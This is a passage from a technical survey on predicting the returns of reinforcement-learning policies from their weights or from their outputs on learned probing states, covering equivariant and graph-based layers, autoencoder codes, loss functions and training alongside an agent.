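Training sets the coefficients a, b, b′, c, c′ and d separately for each matrix of the policy. No weights enter the policy's inputs or leave its outputs, so the layer omits the terms that would use them. For the example policy, which has three matrices, the layer has 22 coefficients, while an unrestricted linear layer from 4,736 weights to 4,736 features has 22.4 million. A full predictor stacks several of the restricted layers with nonlinear functions between them, averages the features of each matrix, and passes the averages to an ordinary network.

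The formula combines the weights that enter a unit with those that leave it, a link that the set encoder loses. But it also treats the policy's inputs as interchangeable with one another, and its outputs likewise, even though a pole's angle and a cart's position are different quantities. Zhou and colleagues offer two corrections. One labels each input and output so that the layer can distinguish them. The other derives a larger layer in which only hidden units may change places. Its number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, which is manageable for a policy with eight observations and two actions but could be impractical for a network with thousands of outputs.

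The evidence so far comes from networks other than policies. Zhou and colleagues predicted the test accuracy of small image classifiers from a collection assembled by Unterthiner and colleagues. They scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of networks the predictor ranks correctly. For classifiers of house numbers, the layer that reorders only hidden units scored 0.931 and per-layer statistics scored 0.843, which correspond to ranking about 97% and 92% of pairs correctly. For classifiers of everyday objects, the gap was small, 0.934 against 0.915. Zhou and colleagues mention policy evaluation as a possible application but did not test it.

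Navon and colleagues independently derived the layer in which only hidden units change places, and proved that a stack of such layers can approximate a forward pass of the network whose weights it takes as input. In principle, such a predictor can compute what a policy would do in a given state, but the proof does not show that training on a few thousand policies will find this solution. They also leave scaling symmetries to later work, and the coefficients in the formula above do not account for the 2¹²⁸ sign combinations of a tanh policy. As a supplement, one could flip the signs of random units in each training policy, which takes little compute.

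The next table gives the number of learned weights in the first layer of four kinds of predictor when that layer computes 64 features. It covers two policies: the example, with hidden layers of 64 units, and a wider one, with hidden layers of 128.

| Input | Hidden layers of 64 | Hidden layers of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| flattened vector | 311,424 | 1,147,008 |
| summary statistics | 2,688 | 2,688 |
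| set encoder | 8,896 | 17,088 |
| equivariant layer, without biases or labels | 1,408 | 1,408 |

The equivariant layer has the fewest weights to learn, but it computes 64 features for each of the policy's weights, or about 303,000 numbers for the smaller policy. Its memory use and running time therefore still grow with the square of the policy's width.

### Policies as graphs, and policies with memory

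An equivariant predictor of this kind fits a single layout. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper, removes this restriction by treating the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each connection. The bias is a feature of the node and the weight a feature of the edge. In a typical graph network, each node then updates its features from those of its neighbours:

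hⱼ ← φ(hⱼ, Σₖ ψ(hₖ, hⱼ, Wⱼₖ))

Here hⱼ holds the features of unit j, and φ and ψ are small networks that all nodes and edges share. The sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the hidden units does not matter. Labels on the input and output nodes preserve their identity. The predictor has the same number of learned weights whatever the size of the policy, so it can learn from policies with different widths and depths, though the computation grows with the number of connections.

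This flexibility does not have to reduce expressive power. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) includes a proof that graph networks can simulate the equivariant layers of Zhou and colleagues if their edges are suitably labeled.

Some tasks require a policy with memory, for instance when the agent cannot see how fast an object is moving. Such a policy is often a recurrent network, whose hidden units receive their own previous values as an extra input. This adds a square matrix of recurrent weights, and its rows and columns refer to the same units. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, the recurrent weights change as follows:

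W → P W Pᵀ

The rows and columns of an ordinary weight matrix between two hidden layers can be reordered independently, but those of a recurrent matrix must be reordered together. A layer designed for the ordinary case would therefore miss part of the structure of recurrent weights. In *Universal Neural Functionals*, Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024) present an algorithm that derives the right layer from a description of which dimensions change order together. For a map from an ordinary matrix to one of the same shape, the algorithm finds four building blocks: the weight itself, the sum of its row, the sum of its column and the sum of the whole matrix. For a recurrent matrix it finds 15. The additional ones can, for example, pick out the diagonal, which holds each unit's connection to itself and affects how long the unit retains a signal. They used the method to predict the performance of recurrent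 networks that translate one sequence into another, a task closer to return prediction than most in this field.

### Compressed spaces of policy parameters

Instead of designing the representation by hand, one can learn a short code for each policy. An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which maps the weights to a code z, and a decoder g, which maps the code back to weights. The plainest version minimises the error in the weights:

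L = ‖θ − g(f(θ))‖²

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, used as input the weights of policies that make a humanoid robot walk, dance or perform a spin kick. Their linear autoencoder compresses each policy's 30,000 to 40,000 parameters into a code of 2,048 numbers, and they use these codes to generate new policies. For each motion, they saved eight networks from each of 750 training runs. Because the code has more dimensions than there were runs, the autoencoder could be reconstructing networks accurately partly by memorizing individual runs.

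Their results also show a weakness of training an autoencoder on weight error, which doesn't account for how much a given error affects performance. Adding noise equal to 10% of the spread of each layer's weights lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 95.9% for walking, but from 99.8% to 62.9% for dancing. The direction of the error also matters. Newly generated dancing policies succeeded 94% of the time, while noisy copies at the same distance from the training networks succeeded 87% of the time.

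Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, therefore compare actions. For N policies and M sampled states, their autoencoder minimises

L = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖π(sⱼ; θᵢ) − π(sⱼ; g(f(θᵢ)))‖²

where π(s; θ) is the action that the policy with parameters θ takes in state s. The decoder may return any of the equivalent copies, or an entirely different network, so long as it acts in the same way. To obtain varied training data, they generate random policies and keep those whose actions differ most from the actions of their nearest neighbours. They report compression by up to five orders of magnitude with most of the range of behaviour intact.

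They conjecture that the code length needed depends on the environment and hardly at all on the size of the policy network. In the two-state environment from the first section, an extreme case, two action probabilities describe any policy completely, even if a network with 10,000 weights computes them. The training also doesn't use rewards, so one set of codes could serve return predictors for several tasks. But the encoder still takes the flattened weight vector as input, so a larger policy network needs a larger encoder. Averaging over sampled states can also hide a small difference in action at the one moment that decides whether a robot falls.

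Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such codes directly on returns in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, with discouraging results. They took randomly initialised policies for two simplified forms of poker and fitted linear predictors of their payoff against an opponent that plays at random. Predictors using the raw weights did worse than always guessing the average payoff, with squared errors 17% higher in Kuhn poker and 10% higher in the larger game, Leduc poker. Autoencoder codes brought no improvement, whether the autoencoder was trained to reproduce the weights or the policy's action probabilities. A plain list of those probabilities in every possible situation cut the error by 72% in Kuhn poker and 22% in Leduc poker.

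A linear predictor can extract little from randomly arranged units, so the failure of the raw weights is unsurprising. The failure of the behaviour-trained codes is more informative, because they should have contained the same information as the list of probabilities. Their error was almost exactly that of the constant guess, which suggests that the encoder gave nearly all policies the same code. Training with a loss that compares behaviour does not help much if the encoder cannot extract the behaviour from the weights. This encoder had no built-in symmetry, and its input policies had three hidden layers of 256 units, or more than 131,000 weights.

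### Language models that read weights as text

In 2026 researchers began pasting a policy's weights into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and asking what the policy does. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts on four game-playing networks, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. The models relied mostly on the first layer, where large weights mark where objects appeared during training. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but missed most of the rules, such as which action whacks a mole. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, got 14 correct answers out of 20 from Claude on Atari policies, but on classic control tasks Claude mostly guessed from the number of inputs and outputs.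 *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise attributes such answers to local arithmetic combined with prior expectations. Naming a game is much easier than predicting a return, because "Breakout" is the right answer whether a Breakout policy scores 5 or 500. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, came closer to what a return predictor needs. Given recurrent policies with 1,218 weights for a repeated game, a midsize open model reported all fifteen requested actions correctly in 34 of 36 replies. The prompts are also long. At the 2.6 tokens per weight that Kundu measured for the most compact formats, a policy with 70,000 weights would fill more than 180,000 tokens.

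## Describing a policy by its answers to learned inputs

A return predictor can use a policy's actions instead of its weights. In the poker experiments of Wang and colleagues, a list of action probabilities in every possible situation predicted payoffs much better than the raw weights did. Such a list is feasible because simplified poker has few situations. Cart Pole has a continuum of states, so a predictor can only use the policy's actions in a small selection of them, which Harb and colleagues learn during training.

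### How fingerprinting works

1. Create K probing states. Each is a vector with as many numbers as an observation, and at first the numbers are random noise.
2. Feed every probing state to the policy and record its output. For a choice between discrete actions, the output is a probability for each action. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, it is the action itself.
3. Join the K outputs into one vector, the fingerprint.
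4. Pass the fingerprint to a small network U, which outputs a predicted return.
5. Compare the prediction with the measured return, and use backpropagation to adjust both the weights of U and the numbers in the probing states.

The probing states x₁, …, x_K are thus part of the predictor, and stay the same for every policy. The prediction is

Ĵ(θ) = U(π(x₁; θ), …, π(x_K; θ))

Harb and colleagues train the predictor on histograms of returns. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) use the squared error (Ĵ(θ) − R)², where Ĵ(θ) is the predicted return and R is the measured return. They compare the predictor to a teacher who learns which questions to ask and how to mark the answers.

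The unusual part is the gradient for the probing states. By the chain rule, the gradient for xₖ is a product of three factors:

2(Ĵ − R) × (change in U per change in the k-th output) × (change in the k-th output per change in xₖ)

The last factor comes from the policy network. Backpropagation runs through the policy but leaves its weights alone.

A toy example shows how one training step adjusts both U and the probing state. The policy multiplies its observation by θ = 2, the only probing state is x = 0.1, and U multiplies the policy's output by u = 1. The prediction is therefore 0.2, while the measured return is 1. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (−0.8) × 0.2 = −0.32 for u and 2 × (−0.8) × 1 × 2 = −3.2 for x. A step of size 0.1 against each gradient gives u = 1.032 and x = 0.42, which raises the prediction to 0.87. In real training, the same probing states are used for every policy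 in the training set, so they move toward inputs where differences in the policies' actions go with differences in their returns.

Because of that last factor, training requires gradients through each policy in the training set, which in practice means access to its weights. Once trained, the predictor needs only a policy's outputs.

Harb and colleagues chose to start the inputs as noise and refine them through training. They also considered starting from states sampled from the environment, reasoning that a policy's behaviour matters most in states it will encounter.

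### For linear policies, probing states are first-layer weights

Harb and colleagues motivate the method with a short argument about linear policies. Take a deterministic policy with one action dimension, π(x; θ) = θᵀx, and put the K probing states side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The fingerprint is

y = θᵀX

Now take a predictor that reads the raw weights and has K units in its first hidden layer. Before applying any activation function, that layer computes

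y = θᵀW

where W holds its learned weights. If W = X, the two vectors are identical. For such policies, learning K probing states amounts to learning the first layer of a predictor that reads θ directly.

It also follows that if a linear policy's observations have four numbers, its outputs at four linearly independent probing states determine θ completely, and a fifth state adds no information.

The argument no longer holds if the policy has a hidden layer. The policy's output is then something like vᵀtanh(Wx), which depends on how the weights of one layer combine with those of the next. A predictor that reads raw weights has to learn this combination from examples, whereas running the policy on probing states computes it exactly.

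### The Cart Pole comparison

Harb and colleagues tested this reasoning on Cart Pole, using the training set described earlier, in which no policy averaged more than 30 out of a possible 100. They trained one predictor on flattened weights and another on fingerprints. They then changed the weights of five randomly initialised policies step by step to raise the predicted return, without collecting new data.

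| Policy | Steps | Best training return | Result with flattened weights | Result with probing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 100 | 30 | about 70 | about 70 |
| one hidden layer of 30 | 400 | 30 | no success | near the maximum of 100 |

For linear policies, the two inputs worked about equally well, as the argument predicts, although the match is not exact in theory because these policies end in a softmax. For policies with a hidden layer, flattened weights failed, while 20 probing states led to near-optimal policies from all five starting points. Policies with a hidden layer got four times as many steps, so their higher score in the second row does not mean they are easier to improve.

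The arbitrary order of hidden units in randomly initialised networks is a likelier cause of the failure than the length of the input. A Cart Pole policy with 30 hidden units has 212 parameters, and the fingerprint has 40 numbers, half of which are redundant because the two action probabilities sum to one. A thousand training policies should be enough to learn from either.

The comparison measures how useful each predictor is for search. It does not include prediction errors on unseen policies, and a predictor with a modest error could still point the search in the wrong direction.

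Evidence from larger tasks is mixed. Faccio and colleagues compared fingerprints with raw weights on policies with two layers of 64 units, and fingerprints did better on Swimmer. The fingerprint version used almost the same settings for every task, while the raw-weight version had its learning rates and noise tuned for each one, so the comparison if anything favoured raw weights. But on a version of Ant, Bohlinger and Peters got worse results from 200 probing states than from raw weights.

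Fingerprints also have the advantage of being smaller than the weights when the policy is wide. The policies in the main experiments of Faccio and colleagues have about 70,000 parameters, but their fingerprints have only 200 numbers per action dimension, which is 400 for Swimmer and 600 for Hopper. The next table shows how many numbers a predictor has to learn to compute 64 features in its first layer, for the example policy with 8 observations and 2 actions. The count includes the probing states.

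| Hidden layers of the policy | Policy parameters | Flattened weights | 200 probing states | 20 probing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two of 64 | 4,866 | 311,424 | 27,200 | 2,720 |
| two of 128 | 17,922 | 1,147,008 | 27,200 | 2,720 |
| two of 256 | 68,610 | 4,391,040 | 27,200 | 2,720 |

The equivariant layer from the previous section has fewer still, at 1,408, but predictors that process every weight can need much more computation. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found that processing a batch of 64 small image networks took 94.6 billion operations with a graph-based predictor and 3.4 billion with 128 probes.

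### How many probing states a task needs

Faccio and colleagues chose 200 probing states as a compromise between stable learning and computation, then repeated their experiments with fewer. With five states, the agent reached a final return of 314 on Swimmer and 2,790 on Hopper, compared with 349 and 2,969 in the main experiments. On Walker, the agent needed at least 50 states to exceed a return of 2,000, and it reached 2,333 with 200.

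These figures come from a predictor trained on noisy copies of a learning agent's current policy. Ranking a broad mixture of unrelated policies may well take more probing states, but the experiments do not test this.

A cloning experiment shows how much a few probing states can convey. Faccio and colleagues trained a predictor with five probing states on Swimmer and picked three of them by hand. They computed the actions of an optimal policy in those three states:

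| Probing state | First action component | Second action component |
|---|---|---|
| first | −0.97 | −0.86 |
| second | −0.18 | −0.99 |
| third | 0.86 | 0.68 |

They then trained a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce only these three actions. It earned a return of 355, against 364 for the original. On Hopper, a network fitted to a good policy's actions in five probing states earned 2,200, against 2,450 for the policy itself.

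The Swimmer clone's behaviour suggests how this works. When the worm's state is close to the first probing state, both components of the action are near −1, as in the table. The worm never comes close to the third probing state, but that state still pulls the actions toward positive values whenever the other two are far away.

The optimal policy's actions in the three probing states amount to six numbers, which are too few to determine a Swimmer policy. Swimmer observations have eight components, so determining even a linear policy would require eight probing states. Countless networks fit the three actions perfectly, and most of them could behave badly in other states. The clone succeeds because a randomly initialised network trained by gradient descent tends to interpolate smoothly between the points it fits, and smooth interpolation is evidently good enough in Swimmer. Faccio and colleagues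 conclude that some of the most common test tasks may require an agent to learn only a few crucial actions. A useful control would be to fit the same network to the optimal policy's actions in three states drawn at random from its path. Without this control, the experiment is at least as much evidence about Swimmer as about the learned probing states.

### What the probing states contain

To make probing states visible, Faccio and colleagues replaced the control task with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The "policy" is a small convolutional network that gives a probability for each of the ten digits, and its reward is the negative of its classification loss on a batch of 1,024 images. The predictor receives only networks and their rewards, without any images or labels.

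The probing states are also images. They begin as noise, and during training, shapes resembling digits emerge in them, sometimes several versions of the same digit. Information about what digits look like can only have come through the classifiers, whose rewards depend on how they respond to digits. Their outputs on a digit-like image therefore predict the reward better than their outputs on noise. With 10 probing states, a classifier trained only to raise its predicted reward reached 82.5% accuracy on test images, and with 50 it reached 87%. Digits still appeared, though less distinctly, in another run where all the training networks were close to guessing, with an accuracy of at most 12%.

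In the control tasks, Faccio and colleagues placed the simulated robot in a learned probing state and let the simulation run. Many of these states were critical moments. From one Hopper state, for example, the robot falls at once if it does nothing, but a single action from a good policy keeps it up for longer. Nothing in the training forces probing states to be physically possible, and two of the five used for the Hopper clone do not correspond to any valid position of the robot.

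On Ant, the probing states exposed a simulator bug. In each probing state, 84 of the numbers shrank to about 0.00000001. These numbers represent contact forces, which the installed version of the simulator always set to zero. Training probably moved them to zero to reduce noise in the fingerprint, since nonzero contact forces would make a policy's output depend on weights that never affect its behaviour in the simulator.

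Learned probes do not always look this meaningful or help this much. Kahana and colleagues trained probes for small image networks and got low-level patterns similar to adversarial noise. When they used random synthetic inputs instead and trained only the rest of the predictor, the results were about as good. In one task, the predictor had to identify the type of clothing in an image from a network that stores the image. With 64 probes, accuracy was 83.2% for random probes and 78.4% for learned ones. They suspect overfitting, since every number in every probe can adapt to the training networks. The same could happen with policies when the training set is small, so it is worth running a baseline that keeps the probing states at their random starting values.

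### Insensitivity to weight symmetries and to layout

The two-unit network from the previous section came in four versions. Here are their outputs at three probing states.

| Network | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | −1.05 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| hidden units swapped | −1.05 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| signs of unit 1 flipped | −1.05 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| only v₁ and v₂ exchanged | 0.78 | 0.18 | −0.75 |

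The three networks that behave identically have the same fingerprint, and the one that behaves differently has a different fingerprint. No weight symmetry changes the fingerprint, including the sign flips that the equivariant layers leave out, and nobody has to work out the symmetries in advance.

The same property helps when a predictor guides changes to a policy. Faccio and colleagues point out in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* that the gradient of a fingerprint-based prediction only points in directions that change the policy's outputs on the probing states, so a gradient step never just replaces the weights with an equivalent set.

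A fingerprint also has the same length whatever the policy's architecture, so a predictor trained on some architectures can be applied to others. Faccio and colleagues used a predictor trained on deeper networks to improve a linear policy, which reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in the training data.

In *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024) use learned inputs to describe a network that is not a policy. Their agent has one network that estimates the value of each action and another that directs exploration toward situations where those estimates are wrong. Because the errors change as the first network learns, the second network receives the first's concatenated action values at a set of learned probing states.

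Inputs and outputs must mean the same thing in every network. Kahana and colleagues give the example of classifiers trained on different sets of classes, whose outputs cannot be compared position by position. The same problem arises for policies if two robots list their sensors in different orders or two training runs rescale observations differently.

### How much the outputs can reveal

Whether a finite fingerprint can identify a policy depends on the activation function. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that almost any 2q + 1 probes are enough for networks with q parameters and an analytic activation function (a type of smooth function, such as tanh). If two such networks agree on all the probes, they agree on every input. The reasoning resembles the argument that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

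For the Swimmer policies with two layers of 256 units, this guarantee requires 137,221 probing states, compared with the 200 that Faccio and colleagues used. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is far above the number normally used in practice. A return predictor can work with far fewer states because it does not have to reconstruct the policy and only has to handle policies from one population.

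No finite set of probes can distinguish every pair of different ReLU networks. Between any two neighbouring probes, three hidden units can produce a bump that is zero at all the probes, so a network with the bump and one without it have the same fingerprint. Policies with the same fingerprint can therefore earn different returns. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that ReLU networks that agree on enough randomly sampled probes are likely to be close on average over the distribution the probes came from.

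Recording the activations of the hidden layers as well reduces the number of probes sharply. For an invertible activation function such as tanh, undoing the activation turns each layer into a set of linear equations:

tanh⁻¹(output of the layer) = W × (input to the layer) + b

Each probe gives one equation per unit. Once there are more probes than units in the widest layer, the equations have a unique solution for almost all networks and probes. The Swimmer policies would need 257 probes instead of 137,221.

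This approach gives up some of the advantages of fingerprints. The hidden activations come in an arbitrary order, so the symmetry problem returns unless the predictor ignores the order, as Sarangi and colleagues' predictor does. The predictor also needs access to the policy's internals. With all their activations, 257 probes yield about 132,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as the policy has parameters. Sarangi and colleagues use far fewer probes, and their method improved on earlier probing methods across several benchmarks of image networks and transformers.

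Bai and colleagues apply a similar idea to policies. For each probing state, they combine the action with activations from the policy's last two layers, and a transformer processes the results. On eight simulated tasks in which a dog or a humanoid must stand, walk, run or fetch, their agent matched or beat carefully tuned versions of two standard algorithms. Bai and colleagues note that the experiments do not show how much the policy representation contributed, because their agent differs from the others in several ways.

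Other researchers feed probes to a single layer, which avoids running the whole network when it is very large, though most policies in this field are small enough to run whole. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes the basic version, in which a layer's weight matrix multiplies a set of learned vectors. *The Reference Matters* (2026) presents this as an extension of earlier work that probed whole models. Multiplying a weight matrix by learned vectors is the same as reading its weights through a linear layer, by the argument about linear policies. Single-layer probes therefore belong as much with the methods of the previous section as with fingerprints.

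### Generating and adapting the probes

Faccio and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is that it uses the same probing states for every policy, though different policies may call for different ones. The start of the episode determines the return of a Hopper policy that falls in the first few steps, while mid-hop states matter more for a policy that hops steadily. They suggest generating probing states dynamically or retrieving them from the agent's own experience.

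Kahana and colleagues learn a short code for each probe and a generator that turns codes into probes, instead of learning each probe's numbers directly. All probes share the generator, which consists of several linear layers with no activation functions between them. The generator can express fewer patterns than learning the probes directly can, and this reduces overfitting. The table shows how well the two kinds of probes ranked image classifiers by accuracy, measured by Kendall's τ.

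| Probes | Learned directly | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 64 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| 128 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

Sixteen generated probes did better than 128 probes learned directly. Part of the gain comes from convolutional layers in the generator, which give the probes the local structure of images. A robot's joint angles and speeds have no such structure, so generated probes might help less with policies that take them as input. The generated probes are also fixed once training ends, and every network receives the same ones.

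In interactive probing, each probe depends on the network's earlier outputs. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, prove that this can reduce the number of probes exponentially. For example, suppose a policy brakes above some speed, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. A fixed set of probes must include one between every pair of neighbouring thresholds, or 1,023 in all. If each probe can depend on the last result, the predictor can halve the range every time and find the threshold in 10 probes. For some sets of n functions, however, both approaches need n − 1 probes.

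Herrmann and colleagues implemented the idea with a recurrent network that reads each output and produces the next probe. They trained 1,000 recurrent networks to generate strings from artificial languages and another 1,000 to classify rotated digits. Each method compressed a network into 16 numbers, which a second network used to imitate the original. The table gives the imitation error, where lower is better.

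| Method | Artificial languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| equivariant layers | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| fixed probes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| interactive probes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Fixed and interactive probes both beat the two methods that read the weights. Interactive probes beat fixed ones on the languages, where the networks differ in how they count symbols, and matched them on the digits, but they made training less stable. When Herrmann and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the methods directly to predict the angle of rotation, fixed probes did better than interactive ones.

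They also predicted how well each recurrent network performs, which is the nearest equivalent to predicting a return. Interactive probes generally did best for the language networks, while equivariant layers that read the weights gave the most consistent results for the digit classifiers.

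## Training the predictor, once or alongside a learning agent

Given a set of policies, their measured returns and a way to represent each policy, training a return predictor is ordinary supervised learning. The remaining choices are the loss function, whether the predictor also takes a state as input, and whether to finish training it before use or keep training it while an agent learns.

### Two loss functions

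The simpler loss is the squared error. For N policies with measured returns Rᵢ, training adjusts the predictor's own weights w to minimise

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − V_w(θᵢ))²

where V_w(θ) is the predicted return. Faccio and colleagues and Bohlinger and Peters both use this loss. If a policy has expected return J and its single-episode returns have variance σ², the expected loss of a prediction v is

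E[(R − v)²] = σ² + (J − v)²

The first term does not depend on v, so the best prediction is J even though every label is noisy. This term is also the lowest average loss a predictor can reach. With σ = 20, as in the earlier example, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 400 on single-episode returns.

Harb and colleagues turn the task into classification. They divide the range between the lowest and highest returns in the data, G_min and G_max, into m bins of equal width h. The predictor outputs a probability ψᵢ for each bin, and the target is a histogram P of the returns that the policy actually earned. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the histogram:

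D(P‖ψ) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/ψᵢ)

To get a single estimate from the bins, they weight the midpoint of each bin by its predicted probability:

Ĵ(θ) = Σᵢ ψᵢ (G_min + h/2 + ih), with i running from 0 to m − 1

Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, there are five bins, and a policy has run for ten episodes.

| Bin | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
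| Measured share | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the first bin contributes to the loss, which is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.11. The estimate is 5 + 9 + 5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 27, while the histogram's mean is 20. The small probabilities in the top two bins account for 8 points of the estimate.

Harb and colleagues used 41 bins for Cart Pole and 51 for Swimmer. They chose bins because the approach had worked well in other deep networks, where it seems to reduce overfitting. They used plain regression for the two-state environment, whose exact values they knew.

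A binned predictor can represent the spread of a policy's returns as well as their average. A policy that always scores 50 and one that scores 0 or 100 with equal probability have the same expected return, so a predictor that outputs only that number can't distinguish them. However, the binned estimate can never exceed the midpoint of the top bin. If the bins stop at 60 because no training episode scored higher, a policy with an expected return of 100 gets an estimate below 60. A search can still use the predictor to find the direction of improvement. A predictor trained on squared error has no such ceiling, so it can predict returns above those in the training data, though these predictions may be wrong.

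The Swimmer results of Faccio, Harb and their colleagues don't show which loss is better, because the two groups also used different policies.

### Adding states and actions to the input

Faccio and colleagues define three functions, which differ in what they take as input besides the policy:

- V(θ) is the expected return from the starting distribution, which is J(θ).
- V(s, θ) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy with parameters θ.
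- Q(s, a, θ) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards.

Averaging Q(s, a, θ) over the policy's action probabilities gives V(s, θ), and averaging V(s, θ) over the distribution of starting states gives V(θ). The table shows all three in the two-state environment from the first section, for a policy that picks each action half the time and one that always picks the first action.

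| Quantity | Half-and-half | Always-first |
|---|---|---|
| V(θ) | −0.157 | 0.684 |
| V(state 1, θ) | −0.618 | −0.015 |
| V(state 2, θ) | 0.304 | 1.382 |
| Q(state 1, first action, θ) | −0.650 | −0.015 |
| Q(state 1, second action, θ) | −0.587 | −0.101 |

In state 1, the second action is better if the agent will follow the half-and-half policy afterwards, because it would soon leave state 2 and giving up reward to get there would be a waste. The first action is better if the agent will always choose the first action afterwards. An ordinary Q function has no policy input, so it can represent the values for only one of these policies at a time.

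The policy input also matters for improving a policy. Suppose an agent wants to raise the average of Q over a set of stored states, and its policy is deterministic. A small change in θ has two effects on Q(s, π(s; θ), θ). It changes the action in state s, and it changes everything the agent does afterwards. The exact gradient adds the two:

(change in Q per change in action) × (change in action per change in θ) + (change in Q per change in its policy input)

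Standard algorithms that learn from other policies' data drop the second term because it cannot be computed from an ordinary Q function. Faccio and colleagues tested their own agent without it. Performance fell sharply in Swimmer and less in Hopper, where they suspect both versions converge to the same mediocre behaviour.

### Learning from single steps

V(θ) can only learn from complete episodes, because its label is the full return. A model that takes a state can learn from single steps through temporal-difference (TD) learning, which uses the relation from the worked example: the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. For a stored step from s to s′ with reward r, taken by the policy θ, the loss is

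(V_w(s, θ) − [r + γV_w(s′, θ)])²

An episode of 1,000 steps then yields 1,000 training examples instead of one. Faccio and colleagues add that TD learning can credit a good action in a bad episode, which a method based on whole episodes cannot do.

A predictor can also learn from fragments of episodes. With a predictor trained on the 200-step Swimmer fragments described earlier, new policies reached a return of 237, compared with 58 for the best policy in the data. Further training lowered the return to 167.

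Training Q(s, a, θ) allows even freer reuse of data. Given the state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on which policy chose the action, so a step taken by one policy can train the prediction for another. The target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′; θ), θ) for any θ being evaluated. Faccio and colleagues pair each step with the policy that took it, while Bai and colleagues use steps from earlier policies to evaluate the agent's current one.

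The drawback is bias, since the target contains the predictor's own estimate. Take the half-and-half policy again and start with all estimates at zero. The first target for state 1 then averages to the mean reward, −0.275, while the true value is −0.618. Closing this gap takes repeated updates rather than more data. If both states are updated in each round, the target for state 1 moves to −0.368 in the second round and −0.422 in the third. In a table like this one, the largest error shrinks by at least a fifth per round when γ is 0.8. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and Bai and colleagues note that TD learning with approximate values and other policies' data can diverge. Full returns are unbiased, but they contain the randomness of every step in the episode.

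TD learning also usually relies on discounting, which can change the task. Faccio and colleagues' TD agents failed to learn Swimmer with γ = 0.99, which gives a reward 500 steps ahead less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Raising γ to 0.999, which increases that weight to 61%, greatly improved the agents' results. The V(θ) predictor avoided this problem because it was trained on undiscounted returns.

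A predictor that takes a state as input can be trained without TD learning. Tang and colleagues train a model of the form V(s, θ) on the full discounted return from each state. They point out that TD targets change during training, which could make it harder for the model to generalise across policies.

### Training once on a fixed collection

In the first of two regimes, researchers collect all the policies and their returns, train the predictor, and then freeze it. Harb and colleagues did this with a predictor that has one hidden layer of 80 units, trained on batches of 32 policies. For Cart Pole they took 3,000 training steps on 1,000 policies, or about 96 passes over the collection. For Swimmer they took 5,000 steps on 2,000 policies, or about 80 passes. Training such a small network takes little compute compared with the rollouts that produced the returns.

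Training the predictor once, on a fixed collection of policies, is easier to get right than training it alongside a learning agent. The labels stay fixed, held-out policies show when the predictor starts to overfit, and anyone can retrain it with other settings on the same data. The weakness is that if the predictor overestimates returns in a region of weight space the collection doesn't cover, no new returns are collected to correct the error.

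Another disadvantage, according to Harb and colleagues, is that their method needs complete episodes before any learning starts, while most reinforcement learning algorithms learn as they go. They proposed V(s, θ) as a remedy because its estimates would change as soon as the policy did.

### Training alongside an agent

In the second regime, an agent produces the training data as it learns. The version that Faccio and colleagues use for V(θ) works as follows.

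```
start with policy weights θ, predictor weights w, and an empty store D
repeat:
    draw random noise ε and set θ' = θ + ε
    run the policy θ' for one episode and add up its rewards to get R
    add the pair (θ', R) to D
    repeat 10 times:
        draw 16 pairs from D at random
        change w to reduce the average of (R − V_w(θ'))² over these pairs
    repeat 10 times:
        change θ to increase V_w(θ)
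```

The agent stores the noisy weights θ′ because they earned the return. Without noise, it would store only the path it has already taken through weight space, and the predictor would have little data for predicting the return after a step in any other direction. Faccio and colleagues found that the agent can get stuck at a local optimum without this noise.

Training the predictor alongside the agent corrects some of the predictor's errors. If the predictor overestimates a policy's return, the agent moves towards that policy, runs noisy copies of it, and stores their low returns. The next round of training then lowers the estimate. But the agent has to perform badly in some episodes before each correction, which may be unacceptable on a physical robot.

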